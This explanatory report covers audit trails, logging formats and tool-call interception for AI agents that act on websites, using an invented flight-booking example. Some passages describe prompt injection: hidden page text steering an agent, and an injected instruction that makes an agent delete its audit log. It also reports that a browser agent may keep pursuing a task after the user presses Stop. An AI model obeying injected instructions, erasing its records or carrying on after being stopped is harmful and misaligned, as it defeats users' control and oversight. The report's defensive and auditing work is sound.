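# Audit trails, sandbox modes and citation overlays for AI agents that act on websites for their users

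## How an AI agent acts on a website and where its actions can be recorded

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal set by its user. Several companies now sell agents that work on ordinary websites, where they open pages, click buttons, fill in forms and, with the user's approval, pay for things. Users seldom watch every step. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes monitoring as the user's most important protection, yet in August 2026 the company let subscribers to its AI Ultra plan request up to 200 multi-step tasks a day.

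Three techniques make an AI agent's work on websites easier to inspect or safer to leave unattended. An audit trail is an ordered record of the agent's actions that lets someone establish later what happened and who was responsible. A sandbox mode restricts the agent's access, or keeps its actions from having real effects, so that a mistake does limited damage. A citation overlay is a display that links a statement in the model's output to the passage, page or screenshot offered as its support. How well any of these works depends on how the agent operates a website and who can record its actions.

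### The action loop

A language model cannot click on anything. It takes in text and images and produces text, so a program around it has to turn that text into mouse movements and keystrokes and then return the result. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, breaks the cycle into five steps:

1. The developer's program sends the task to the model and gives it a tool for operating a computer.
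2. The model returns one or more proposed actions, such as a click at a given point on the screen, a scroll or some text to type.
3. The program carries out the actions, in order, in a browser or a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software).
4. The program takes a screenshot of the changed page and sends it to the model.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model proposes no further action. What it writes then is its final answer to the user.

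Every action therefore involves both a request from the model and an operation performed by the browser, and the two can differ. For instance, a developer who shrinks the screenshots to cut processing costs has to convert the model's coordinates back to the scale of the real screen. A mistake in that conversion would make the browser click the wrong button, and a record of the model's requests alone would not reveal it.

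Not every action gets its own screenshot. According to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, its model Claude can return a batch of actions, such as a click, a line of typing and a request for a screenshot. The program answers the first two with "OK", and only the final screenshot shows their effect. If one action fails, the program skips the rest of the batch and reports this to the model. Anthropic advises developers who want a human to confirm consequential actions to run that check before each action in a batch, because a single batch can complete a multistep action. Batches also make it harder to reconstruct what happened. If the agent ticked a box and the site unticked it before the screenshot, the tick might not appear in any screenshot.

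Many agents also read the page's structure. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* gives the model both screenshots and the accessibility tree, the outline of headings, buttons and fields that a browser builds for screen readers and similar aids. In an example from Playwright's *Snapshots*, part of the documentation for a browser automation tool, a to-do page becomes an indented list with a heading, a text box, two checkboxes and some links, each with a reference such as "e10". To tick the first box, the model sends a command to click e10. This is more precise than clicking at coordinates on a screenshot, but a log entry that reads "click e10" is useless later unless someone also saved the outline that shows e10 was a checkbox, just as logged coordinates are useless without their screenshot.

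OpenAI's developer guide also describes a less common set-up, in which the model writes short scripts with loops and conditions instead of issuing single actions, and a program runs them in the browser. One script may produce dozens of clicks or none, depending on what it finds on the page. An investigator therefore needs a record of the run to learn which of the possible actions the agent took.

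The changed page goes back to the model as input, so the page's author can influence the agent's next action. This makes prompt injection possible, in which the agent reads text that someone has placed in a page or document and wrongly treats it as an instruction. The text may be invisible to a person looking at the same page. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls prompt injection the primary new threat facing all browsers with agents, and notes that it can appear in a user review or in third-party content embedded in an otherwise legitimate site. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude will in some circumstances follow commands on a webpage even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

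The user can also see content that the agent never receives. Browsers distinguish websites by origin, which combines the scheme (such as https), host (the site's name) and port (a numbered connection point on the server). In the design Parker describes, Chrome withholds embedded content, such as advertisements, from the model when the content's origin is unrelated to the task. A screenshot of what the user saw is therefore weak evidence of what the agent read.

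### Three ways to connect an agent to a website

What an agent can do on a website depends mostly on whose authority it acts under. When a user signs in, the website stores a cookie in the browser, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request. The site treats requests with this cookie as the user's own until the cookie expires or the user signs out. Anyone who controls the browser during this logged-in session can act as the user without knowing the password.

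The first arrangement puts the agent in the user's own browser, as Google does with auto browse, a feature of Gemini in Chrome. McNeal (2026), in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, reports that in December 2026 Google extended it from the AI Pro and Ultra plans to AI Plus subscribers in the United States and India. *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, for all paid plans, with the version in Chrome's side panel still in beta. OpenAI also has an extension, which it upgraded in October 2026 and offers on every ChatGPT plan, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*. OpenAI's own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, stopped working on 9 August 2026.

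An agent in this position can reach the sites the user can reach, including those where the user is already signed in. With the user's permission, Google Password Manager can sign in for Gemini without giving it the password. Claude can request a login from the password manager 1Password, which fills it in directly once the user approves with a fingerprint or face scan. These measures keep the password out of the model's input and any record of that input, but they do not limit what the agent can do once it is signed in.

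In the second arrangement, the agent uses a remote browser on the provider's computers. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, has one. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says the browser is available on paid plans other than Go in supported regions. It keeps its own cookies and cannot access the tabs, history, saved passwords or existing sign-ins on the user's device. When a site requires a login, the task pauses and the user types the password into a form that sends it straight to the remote browser. The model does not see the password, and OpenAI states that ChatGPT does not store it. The signed-in session stays on the provider's computers for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. The task can continue after the user switches off their own computer.

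In the third arrangement, the agent uses a programming interface (API) instead of the webpage. An API is a set of commands that other programs can call, and many services offer one. The model names a command and supplies the details, such as the date and two airports for a flight search. The developer's application then runs the command and returns the result under the call's identifier. OpenAI also supports a variant in which its own systems call a remote server that offers the tools, so the developer's application is not always the party that contacts the service. The calling program usually presents an access token instead of a cookie. The token is a string of characters, issued by the service, that gives the program permission to do certain things, often for a limited time. It can allow much less than a logged-in session, which normally allows whatever the user could do by hand. For example,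 a token might let a program read a calendar but not delete anything in it.

Real products don't always fit these categories. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* says that the app's browser runs on the user's machine but keeps its own browser state, so the user may have to sign in again there. In that browser, a website can also offer the agent ready-made commands through WebMCP, a proposed web standard. These commands resemble API calls, but OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* says that they run in the user's signed-in session, so they act with the permissions of the user's login.

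A single task can also move between arrangements. ChatGPT Work chooses whether to use a connected app, the cloud browser or both. In July 2026, Google's Gemini Spark agent gained the ability to use a person's logged-in Chrome accounts (Coimbra and Dsilva, 2026, *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome*). If the user shuts the laptop halfway through a task, Spark may continue in a remote browser, and Google warns that browsing data can then be stored in two places. Pressing Stop in Chrome's side panel does not necessarily end the task either, since Gemini may look for another way to continue, including the remote browser. The user may therefore not know which arrangement carried out which step, and the records of one task can be spread across several places even when only one company is involved.

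### Four places to keep a record

A log is a list of entries that a program writes as events happen, usually with the time of each. A trace records one task from start to finish and may draw on many log entries. Logs and traces of a web agent's actions can come from four places, each of which gives a partial view.

| Place | What a record there can hold | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The user's instruction, the screenshots and page text that went to the model, the actions it proposed, its messages | Page changes between screenshots, steps the user performed by hand, whatever the website did internally |
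| Browser or operating system | Addresses visited, clicks and keystrokes, network requests, the page as it loaded | The reason for an action, calls that went directly to a programming interface, the website's own processing |
| Website or service | The requests that arrived, the account or token behind them, the submitted form, the order and payment | The user's instruction, the other sites the agent consulted, often whether a person or an agent clicked |
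| User | The instruction, the approvals, the agent's report, a confirmation email, a card statement | Steps nobody watched, the content of pages at the time |

The parties in the table often record less than they could. OpenAI's June 2026 guide *Codex Chrome extension*, which uses an earlier name for the extension, stated that the company kept no separate complete record of the agent's actions in Chrome. OpenAI stored browser activity only when it became part of the model's context, the material the model works from, such as page text, screenshots and tool calls. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, which describes a product the company has since withdrawn, explains that the agent took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser. For business customers, the logs available for compliance checks included conversations but not the agent's individual actions.

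Stopping screenshots when the user takes over makes sense because that is when people type passwords, but it may also be when they pay. Auto browse may hand the final step of a purchase to the user. A product that did this and also suspended its screenshots would have no picture of the most important click, the one that completes the purchase.

Chrome's history uses an icon to mark the sites that Gemini visited, but it does not show which buttons the agent pressed on them. The conversation is stored separately, in Gemini Apps Activity, and the user can delete both records. When an agent works in the user's own Chrome, the browser record can be used to check the model provider's record, at least if different companies make the browser and the model. With a remote browser, the provider runs both the browser and the model, so neither record is an independent check on the other. If the agent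 acts through a programming interface, there may be no browser record at all.

The website has the best evidence of what it sold and to which account, but no evidence of what the user wanted, which is nearly all the user knows first-hand. Chrome displays a work log, a list of the agent's steps, during the task, and Anthropic saves Claude's newer side-panel sessions to the user's history, but the agent provider's software produces both records. The user's only records from other sources are the confirmation email and the card statement.

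### An invented example

Suppose a user asks an agent for a refundable economy flight under 200 euros. The agent searches two booking sites and compares the fares. It chooses a 189-euro ticket, fills in the passenger form with the user's details, and asks for approval to pay. The user, reading on a phone on a train, approves. The agent pays and reports that it has booked the flight. A week later the user has to cancel and learns from the booking site that the ticket is non-refundable.

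This story could happen without an attack or a spectacular failure. Google says auto browse might make mistakes such as following instructions incorrectly, clicking the wrong button and confirming a task as done when it is not. It also tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases. But several different causes could explain the story. The site may have mislabelled the fare. The agent may have confused a ticket that allows changes with one that allows refunds, or chosen the right fare and lost the selection when the form reloaded.

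The user would now want to know what the booking site showed about refunds when the agent read the page, and whether the agent opened the fare conditions. They would also want to know which fare the agent selected, whether that fare was still selected when it paid, and whether any text on either site steered it towards this ticket. It would also matter whether the user, while on the train, approved a refundable ticket or only a route and a price. For each of these answers, the user would need to know which company holds the evidence, whether it will hand that evidence over, and how to tell that nobody has changed it.

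## What a record must contain before an agent can be audited

The user with the non-refundable ticket wants to know what the agent did, whether it followed the instructions and who is responsible if it did not. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) begins with the same questions about an office agent that emailed information it should not have disclosed, and sets out what a record must contain before anyone can answer them.

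The goal is accountability, which means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with the rules and who was responsible for any violation. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do this. Auditing is the work of reconstructing the agent's behaviour, checking it against the rules and assigning responsibility.

Developers often collect telemetry, the events and measurements that a running program sends out, to find errors and slow steps. A developer who is debugging a failed booking may need only the name of the tool and the error message. An auditor needs to know who approved the payment and whether an employee could have edited the log afterwards, which hardly matters for debugging. In live monitoring, a person or program watches the agent at work and can intervene, for example by stopping a suspicious payment.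 This can work even if no record is saved. An audit usually starts after the event, and the people involved may disagree about what happened.

### The audit verdict

In the scheme of Nian and colleagues, a complete audit ends in a verdict V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), and each of its five parts depends on one condition. Here s is the action under examination, c is the context in which the agent took it, and ν (nu) is the finding, either "comply" or "violate". The verdict also includes r, the responsible person or component (or a chain of several), and σ (sigma), which is whatever protects the record against unnoticed changes.

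| Condition | Part of the verdict | What the auditor asks |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | s | What happened? |
| Lifecycle coverage | c | In what context? |
| Policy checkability | ν | Can the record settle whether the agent broke a rule? |
| Responsibility attribution | r | Who was responsible? |
| Evidence integrity | σ | Can the auditor trust the record? |

Any of these five conditions can fail while the others hold. For example, a log might describe every action in detail and still be worthless in a dispute because the company that keeps it can rewrite it. Nian and colleagues argue that proposals for a sixth condition either reduce to one of the five or, like privacy, limit how a system may collect evidence. They have no formal proof that the list is complete. The list follows from the form of the verdict, so anyone who thinks an audit should also establish how much harm the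 agent did would have to add a condition.

### Scoring the flight booking

The paper's appendix gives formulas for measuring each condition, which the flight booking can illustrate with invented numbers. Suppose the task consisted of 12 relevant actions. The agent searched two sites, opened the fare conditions on each, selected the 189-euro fare, entered the passenger's details and submitted the form. The form reloaded, so the agent selected the fare again. It then asked for approval, received it, paid and saved the confirmation. The log contains nine of these actions but lacks the second fare selection, the approval request and the approval.

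The action coverage rate (ACR) is the share of relevant actions about which the record holds any information at all:

ACR = recorded relevant actions ÷ all relevant actions = 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75

An auditor cannot get the 12 from the log, because the log may be missing some actions. The number must come from another source, such as the website's own records or a test run in which the auditor knows every action in advance.

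An action can appear in a log and still be impossible to reconstruct. Record fidelity (RF) therefore measures how complete the entries are. For each recorded action, the auditor divides the number of required fields present by the number required, and then averages the results. Suppose every action requires six fields: the time, the web address, the kind of action, its details (such as the button pressed or the amount entered), the program that carried it out and the page that resulted. Nine actions should then have 54 fields. This log never saves the resulting page, so it has 45:

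RF = 45 ÷ 54 ≈ 0.83

Dividing the totals gives the same answer as averaging here because every action requires the same number of fields.

A log can easily have high coverage but low fidelity. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes an "action audit trail", a reusable design for programmers that is meant to record every action and the reasons for it. In the paper's sample code, however, the entry written before each action holds only the time, the session, the name of the action and the phase. Two of these match the six fields above, so a log made up of such entries could score 1 for coverage but only 0.33 for fidelity.

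Lifecycle coverage measures how many of a task's stages appear in the log. The auditor groups consecutive actions that belong to the same stage. The flight example has seven stages: searching (two actions), reading the conditions (two), choosing the fare and filling in the form (three), retrying after the reload (one), approval (two), payment (one) and confirmation (one). Five of them appear in the log.

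Lifecycle phase coverage (LPC) = observed stages ÷ all stages = 5 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.71

A companion figure, gap burden (GB), adds up the length of the missing stages in steps or in time. Here it is three steps. Nian and colleagues report that current traces rarely show retries and approvals as separate stages. In their office example, a policy check blocks the agent's first email, and the agent rewrites the message and gets human approval on the second attempt. An auditor who saw only a log of the sent email could not tell whether it was an ordinary message or an attempt to get around the check.

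Attribution completeness (AC) is the share of relevant actions for which the record contains the whole chain of responsibility, from the program that carried out the action back to the person who requested the task. Suppose each chain in the flight booking consists of the browser, the agent and the user. Six log entries include an identifier for the user's request, while the other three go back only to the agent.

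AC = actions with a complete chain ÷ all relevant actions = 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5

The three unrecorded actions also lower this score. The average recovered chain has two members, since (6 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 0) ÷ 12 = 2.

Evidence integrity is graded by level rather than as a fraction. At level 0, someone can change entries without leaving a trace, as in an ordinary database table. Level 1 is a log that only accepts additions. Level 2 adds a hash chain, in which each entry carries a digital fingerprint of the previous one. Level 3 adds digital signatures that outsiders can check.

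Under the paper's definition, the booking is auditable if each score reaches a threshold set by the operator and the gap burden stays below its limit. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on choosing the thresholds. The scores also give every relevant action equal weight, which is a weakness. If the log had lacked the two searches and the saved confirmation instead, ACR would still be 0.75, but the user would have the approval and the second fare selection, which are far more useful in this dispute.

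### How one missing field leaves rules undecidable

Nian and colleagues assess policy checkability only for structural policies, which are rules that a program can check. The result of checking a record against such a rule is comply, violate or undecidable. Suppose five rules apply to the flight booking.

| Rule | What the auditor needs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays no more than 200 euros | The amount paid | Comply |
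| The agent opens the fare conditions before it pays | The times of both actions | Comply |
| The agent pays on the site where it selected the fare | The web addresses of both actions | Comply |
| Payment needs the user's prior approval | The approval and its time | Undecidable |
| The payment page labels the fare as refundable | The page itself | Undecidable |

The structural policy decidability rate (SPDR) is the share of rules that are decidable, here 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. The agent passes all three decidable rules, but none of them explains how the user got the wrong ticket.

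An auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the approval rule, because this recorder never logs approvals. The log would look the same whether the user approved the payment or the agent paid without asking. Treating the missing approval as a violation would wrongly accuse an agent that had asked, while ignoring it would clear an agent that had not.

Nian and colleagues state this as a general proposition. A rule is undecidable if even one field it requires is absent from the log entries for every step that could help to decide it. The proof is that the auditor needs every required field to appear somewhere in the combined entries for those steps, and a field absent from each entry is also absent from the combination.

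The paper calls this "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from the definition of "undecidable". It matters in practice because recording more clicks would not make the approval rule decidable. The same is true of every other rule that depends on approvals, such as one requiring the approved amount to match the amount paid.

The proposition does not work in reverse, because whole actions may be missing even if every entry is complete. If a rule allows one payment per task, a log with one fully recorded payment does not prove that the agent paid only once. LPC also cannot distinguish a stage that never took place from one that the recorder missed. Nian and colleagues suggest that each stage may need explicit start and end markers, and they leave this as an open problem. In the flight example, an entry reading "payment started, no approval requested" would show that the agent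 violated a rule that was otherwise undecidable.

The log entry "approved, 14:05" satisfies the rule, but an auditor cannot tell from it whether the user approved a refundable ticket or only a route and a price. To answer that part of the user's question, the auditor needs the text of the approval screen and has to judge what a reasonable person would have understood by it. The paper's formulas do not cover such questions of meaning.

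### Earlier proposals

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) approaches the subject from the perspective of regulators. It defines visibility as information about who uses AI agents, where, why and how, and examines three ways to obtain more of it: identifiers that show when an agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring and activity logs. The paper notes that the company operating an agent generally has access to all its outputs, whereas a website the agent uses, such as a flight-booking site, receives only those that concern it.

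Chan and colleagues wanted this information to address several risks, including malicious use, overreliance on agents and harms that become apparent only across many uses or over a long time, such as bias in a hiring agent. The five conditions address only whether the record of one task is good enough. A year later, *Governing AI Agents* (2025) concluded that visibility into agents was still limited. Nian and colleagues object that Chan and colleagues did not build an end-to-end audit system, although they have not demonstrated one themselves.

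*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) offers a more concrete design and a small working implementation. Each entry in the audit trail has an identifier, a time, the system and the person or program involved, the type of event, the model, dataset and deployment concerned, further details, and fingerprints that link it to the previous entry. Human decisions get their own entries. When a manager approves a release or waives a normal safeguard, the trail records who decided, why and within what limits.

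An organisation in a high-risk field could then require the trail to show an approval before any deployment. This rule has the same form as "payment needs prior approval", and an auditor can check whether it was followed because the design treats approvals as events. Nian and colleagues still rate the design as only partly meeting their policy checkability condition, because it does not specify a program to check the rules.

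The larger difference is that Ojewale and colleagues track a model through training, adaptation, release and monitoring, and do not define entries for an agent's individual clicks and payments. For the flight booking, their trail could show which version of the model was running that day and who approved its release, but not whether the agent had opened the fare conditions. An investigator may need both kinds of record, because a log of this one booking would not show whether an update the week before had made the model worse at reading fare tables.

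### What the scan and the runtime test measured

Nian and colleagues use results from a security scanner, Agent Audit, to assess how well current agent software is prepared for audits. The scanner checks source code and configuration files for weaknesses without running the program. It produced 617 findings across six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. It classed 269 of them as critical, and 64% of all findings concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

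Nian and colleagues acknowledge that none of this directly measures auditability, but they argue that software lacking basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. The argument is plausible for evidence integrity, since an attacker who can run commands on a machine may also be able to alter its logs. It is weaker for the other conditions, because a program with a dangerous tool could still log every use of that tool in full, while a very secure program could log nothing.

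The scanner's findings are also only suspected flaws. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) tested the scanner on 22 code samples containing 42 known flaws. It found 40 of them and raised six false alarms, but its developers had compiled the benchmark themselves. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much poorer results on two widely used open-source programs. Manual checks confirmed none of the scanner's findings in Langflow and three in Aider. The false alarms in Langflow included dummy keys in test files, which the scanner had flagged as real credentials. Lv, Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival tool, so they also had an interest in the outcome.

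The appendix to *Auditable Agents* gives another reason for caution. A later version of Agent Audit produced 680 raw findings when run on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, and automatically classed 615 of them as likely false positives. Most of those concerned privileges that OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions, so the proportion may differ for other projects. In the scan of the six projects, 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier.

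*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run. It extracts the text from each call, searches it for 22 suspicious patterns and checks the call against the operator's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for human review, and records the decision in a signed, hash-chained log. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, this added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. A model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so users would be unlikely to notice the delay.

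AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a collection its developers put together. It also raised false alarms on six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were database queries containing an "or" condition that resembled a known form of attack.

The timing comes from a local installation, and Yuan and colleagues do not list signing or storing the entries among the steps it includes, though both may well take little time. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes another prototype for checking tool calls, in which a hash-chained audit entry takes 0.73 microseconds.

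A more serious limitation for browser agents is the type of call tested. The 500 harmless calls included database queries, file reads, API requests and text processing. A browser command such as "click e10" contains almost nothing for a pattern search to match, and it tells an auditor little without the saved page outline. AEGIS also cannot control calls that bypass its software. For the calls it does record, it captures the immediate executor and the session but not the whole chain back to the user.

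The group behind *Auditable Agents* also built the tools that support its argument. Everyone who wrote the Agent Audit and AEGIS papers, except Su, also co-wrote *Auditable Agents*. A third tool, which tries to recover who wrote what when logs are missing, comes from the same group. Nian and colleagues disclose this and say that independent replication would strengthen their case. They also say that they have not taken any deployed system through a complete audit and that they examined no commercial agents. Their evidence reasonably supports the claim that detailed, signed logging of tool calls can be fast, but it does not show how the browser agents now on sale would score on the five conditions.

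To make such comparisons possible, they propose that developers publish an "Auditability Card" answering six questions, one for each condition and one about what happens when logs are missing. Some companies have already disclosed some of this information. For instance, OpenAI said in June 2026 that it kept no separate complete record of its agent's actions in Chrome, which would belong under the first question.

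### Can there be accountability without a record?

Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is almost true by their definitions, which require an auditor to determine compliance and responsibility from the record alone. A system with an inadequate record cannot meet that requirement. The claim is more interesting if accountability is defined without presupposing a record.

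Ojewale and colleagues describe accountability as requiring identifiable actors, ways to question them and hold them responsible, and possible consequences, all supported by records. By this standard, a good record is not enough, because a user could prove that the agent bought the wrong fare and still find no complaints procedure and nobody who has to pay.

A record may not always be necessary, because a rule can assign responsibility in advance. For example, Google says users are responsible for what Gemini does during a task. If that holds, the user bears the cost of the ticket, and nobody needs to investigate what the agent did. A law could instead make the provider pay whenever a ticket doesn't match the user's instruction. The user would then need to produce the instruction and the ticket, but not a log of clicks.

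Rules of this kind determine who pays, but they do not establish whether the agent, the booking site or an attacker caused the error, and the provider may not learn how to prevent a repeat. The claim is therefore convincing where responsibility depends on fault, but much less so where a rule fixes liability beforehand. It is also too strong for individual disputes. The hypothetical flight log would fail any demanding set of thresholds, but it is enough to show that the agent stayed within the 200-euro limit.

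Even a complete record may not establish fault. Ojewale and colleagues point out that audit trails show the order of events without proving that one caused another. If the log shows that the form reloaded and the agent then paid for a non-refundable fare, the reload is an obvious possible cause, but an investigator would still have to test that explanation, perhaps by repeating the booking on the same site.

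### Blocking harm and recording it

One objection is that preventing harm matters more than documenting it, since a log does not bring back the money from a mistaken payment. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback, and an instruction hidden in the feedback causes the agent to issue a database command that deletes the audit log. A program that blocks the command preserves the log, which a program that only records events could lose.

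Nian and colleagues agree that blocking matters but argue that a record is still needed, because someone may have to explain why the system blocked an action, trace an action that it allowed, or find out who overrode a warning. A program that intercepts each action can also record it, as AEGIS does, but a developer with a limited budget still has to decide whether to build blocking or recording first. There is a good case for starting with blocking where the agent can do something irreversible, such as transferring a large sum. In the flight example, blocking might have achieved little, because the price was within the limit, the user had approved the payment, and nothing about the purchase looked like an attack.

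Many blocking rules also depend on a record of earlier events. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review of methods for restricting agents, describes systems that check each call against the history of previous calls. These systems can enforce such rules only when the monitor observes the relevant calls. For example, a program that enforces "payment needs prior approval" must look up whether the user has approved. If nothing recorded the approval, neither the program at the moment of payment nor an auditor a week later can tell whether the user gave it, so the program must either block every payment or allow them all.

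## Logging formats and legal duties to keep logs

A developer can leave approvals out of a log unless a format, a customer or a law requires them. The OpenTelemetry project publishes conventions for recording what an AI agent does, mainly for debugging. Raza Sharif of CyberSecAI Ltd has proposed a format for audits. The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to keep logs, but probably not for an agent that books flights for consumers.

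### OpenTelemetry's spans for agents

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for telemetry. It records a task as a set of spans, each covering one timed step. The spans of a task share a trace ID, and each holds the ID of the step that started it, so software can arrange them as a tree. The project also publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names for the details in a span. Without them, one program might store the model's name under "model" and another under "llm", and a search for either label would miss some entries.

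The database company Greptime (2026) says the project's working group on generative AI started in April 2024. The group first covered calls to language models, and later agents and their tools.

A span called "invoke_agent" covers a whole run of an agent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires this span to include the type of operation and the model's provider, as well as the agent's name and version, the requested model and a conversation ID where these are available. It recommends further details, such as the model that responded and the number of tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes). The user's instruction and the model's answer are opt-in, so the software records them only if the developer switches them on.

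Each use of a tool has its own span, "execute_tool", which OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines. When the flight agent clicks the button to pay, the span might look like this (the values are invented):

| Field | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Span name | execute_tool browser_click | Part of every span |
| Trace ID | 5f0c…91 | Part of every span |
| Parent span | ID of the "invoke_agent" span | Part of every span below the top level |
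| Start and end | 14:05:20.112 to 14:05:22.498 | Part of every span |
| gen_ai.operation.name | execute_tool | Required |
| gen_ai.tool.name | browser_click | Recommended |
| gen_ai.tool.type | function | Recommended if available |
| gen_ai.tool.call.id | call_31 | Recommended if available |
| gen_ai.tool.call.arguments | {"ref": "e42"} | Opt-in |
| gen_ai.tool.call.result | {"page": "Booking confirmed, total 189.00 EUR"} | Opt-in |

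By default, the last two rows are missing. The span then shows that the agent clicked on something and that the step took about 2.4 seconds. The arguments are useful only with a saved page outline, and the price appears only in the result.

OpenTelemetry says that instructions, inputs and outputs are sensitive and often large. Storing them can be expensive, privacy rules may restrict it, and the engineers who maintain a system should not necessarily see its users' data. A developer can therefore record no content, record it in the spans, or store it elsewhere and put a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for live systems with a lot of data or sensitive data. However, its documentation still listed a common format for those references as a to-do item, so one vendor's software may be unable to find content that another's stored.

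Neither span has a standard attribute for the person who requested the task or for that person's approval. A developer can add both under custom names, but other developers' tools will not be able to interpret them.

The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry (2026) created a separate repository for them on 5 May 2026, and a notice in the old documentation, *Moved*, directs readers there. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June and reports that, as of 21 August, the new repository had no official release and still labelled the conventions "Development". Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells software that exports data in this format, so the company has little reason to understate the conventions' maturity.

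The attribute names in the table come from the documentation as it stood before the move, and they may change. OpenTelemetry told developers whose software followed version 1.36 or earlier to keep using the old names by default until the user asked for the new ones. As a result, two products that follow the project's advice can record the same click differently.

### Why debugging data falls short of an audit trail

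Busy services often keep only a sample of their traces, because a few hundred are usually enough to diagnose a slow page. An operator that keeps one trace in ten will most likely have no record of any particular booking. Some operators wait until a task has ended and then keep every trace that contains an error, but this would not help the user with the non-refundable ticket, because every click worked.

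An operator that wants to keep a record of every payment but only a sample of other actions cannot rely on the attributes that OpenTelemetry lists for sampling. Software should supply these attributes at the start of a span, and for a tool call the only one listed is the type of operation. The sampling program can usually read the span's name too, but "execute_tool browser_click" could mean paying for a ticket or closing a cookie banner.

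OpenTelemetry also recommends that any program for uploading content run even for steps that sampling discards. An operator might therefore have the text of a payment page but no span showing which step it came from.

These conventions do not protect spans against alteration. They recommend that an upload program be able to modify the span and its messages, which is useful for removing a password before storage. An auditor cannot tell from the resulting span whether someone removed a password or a fare condition.

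These are mostly problems with the defaults. A developer could switch off sampling, turn on content capture, add attributes for the user and the approval, and send everything to a store that signs each entry. An auditor would then have a usable record in OpenTelemetry's format. But a customer cannot tell from a product's claim to support OpenTelemetry whether its developer did any of this.

### The Agent Audit Trail draft

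*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format that makes much more of this compulsory. Its second version, numbered 01, appeared on 19 August 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF publishes many of the Internet's technical standards, but anyone can submit a draft, and an individual draft is not an IETF standard.

The intended status in Sharif's draft, "Standards Track", is the author's aim and does not reflect a decision by the IETF. The IETF's document tracker listed the March 2026 version as an individual submission, with no publication stream and no responsible area director (the official who would take it through review). The August version expires on 19 February 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

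In this format, each event becomes a record in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Every record must contain 12 fields. The right-hand column shows how an independent recorder might fill them in just before the flight agent pays.

| Field | What it holds | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| record_id | A random, unique ID | 3e7b…c2 |
| timestamp | The time of the event | 2026-10-05T14:05:20.112Z |
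| agent_id | A lasting ID for this agent | urn:agent:flight-booker.example |
| agent_version | The version of the agent's software | 3.2.0 |
| session_id | An ID shared by all records of the session | 91af…07 |
| action_type | One of seven kinds of event | tool_call |
| action_detail | Details that depend on the kind of event | Tool "browser_click", fingerprint of its parameters |
| outcome | Success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated | success |
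| trust_level | How well the agent's identity has been verified, from L0 to L4 | L2 |
| record_phase | Whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action | pre_execution |
| parent_record_id | The ID of the previous record | 77d0…1b |
| prev_hash | A digital fingerprint of the previous record, which forms a hash chain | a41c…e9 |

The seven kinds of event are tool calls, tool responses, decisions by the agent, delegation to another agent, escalation to a human or a higher authority, errors, and lifecycle events such as the start and end of a session. A delegation record must identify the second agent and its trust level. A session starts with a record that should list the agent's tools and settings, and it should end with a record that holds a fingerprint of the whole session.

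Another 15 fields are optional. Some describe the action, including the model used, the time taken, the estimated cost, a risk score, the country whose law applies and the result of a check against sanctions lists. Others record a human's intervention and the reasons why a program blocked an action, for which there are nine standard codes. The recorder can add fingerprints of the input, the output and the full content. The remaining fields help an auditor judge the record itself, and hold a digital signature, a one-time number to guard against replayed records, a timestamp from an outside authority and the ID of the component that wrote the entry.

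Sharif's most useful addition in the August version is the record_phase field. A log written after the event can show that the agent did not pay, but not whether a policy check stopped the payment or the payment failed. The draft therefore requires a recorder to log a denied decision before the action would have taken place. For systems classed as high-risk under the AI Act, it requires a record before every payment, and another should follow the payment.

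However, the recorder fills in this field itself, so a dishonest or badly written program could enter "pre_execution" after the payment. Sharif calls this a violation of the format, but an auditor would need other evidence to detect it, such as an outside timestamp later than the bank's record of the payment.

At the two lowest trust levels, the agent may write its own records. From L2 upwards, the draft recommends an independent recorder, such as a gateway that all the agent's requests pass through. Sharif argues that such a recorder has no incentive to omit or change anything, which is true if an outside party runs it. If the agent's provider runs the gateway, the model can no longer tamper with the log, but the company still has an interest in how a dispute ends.

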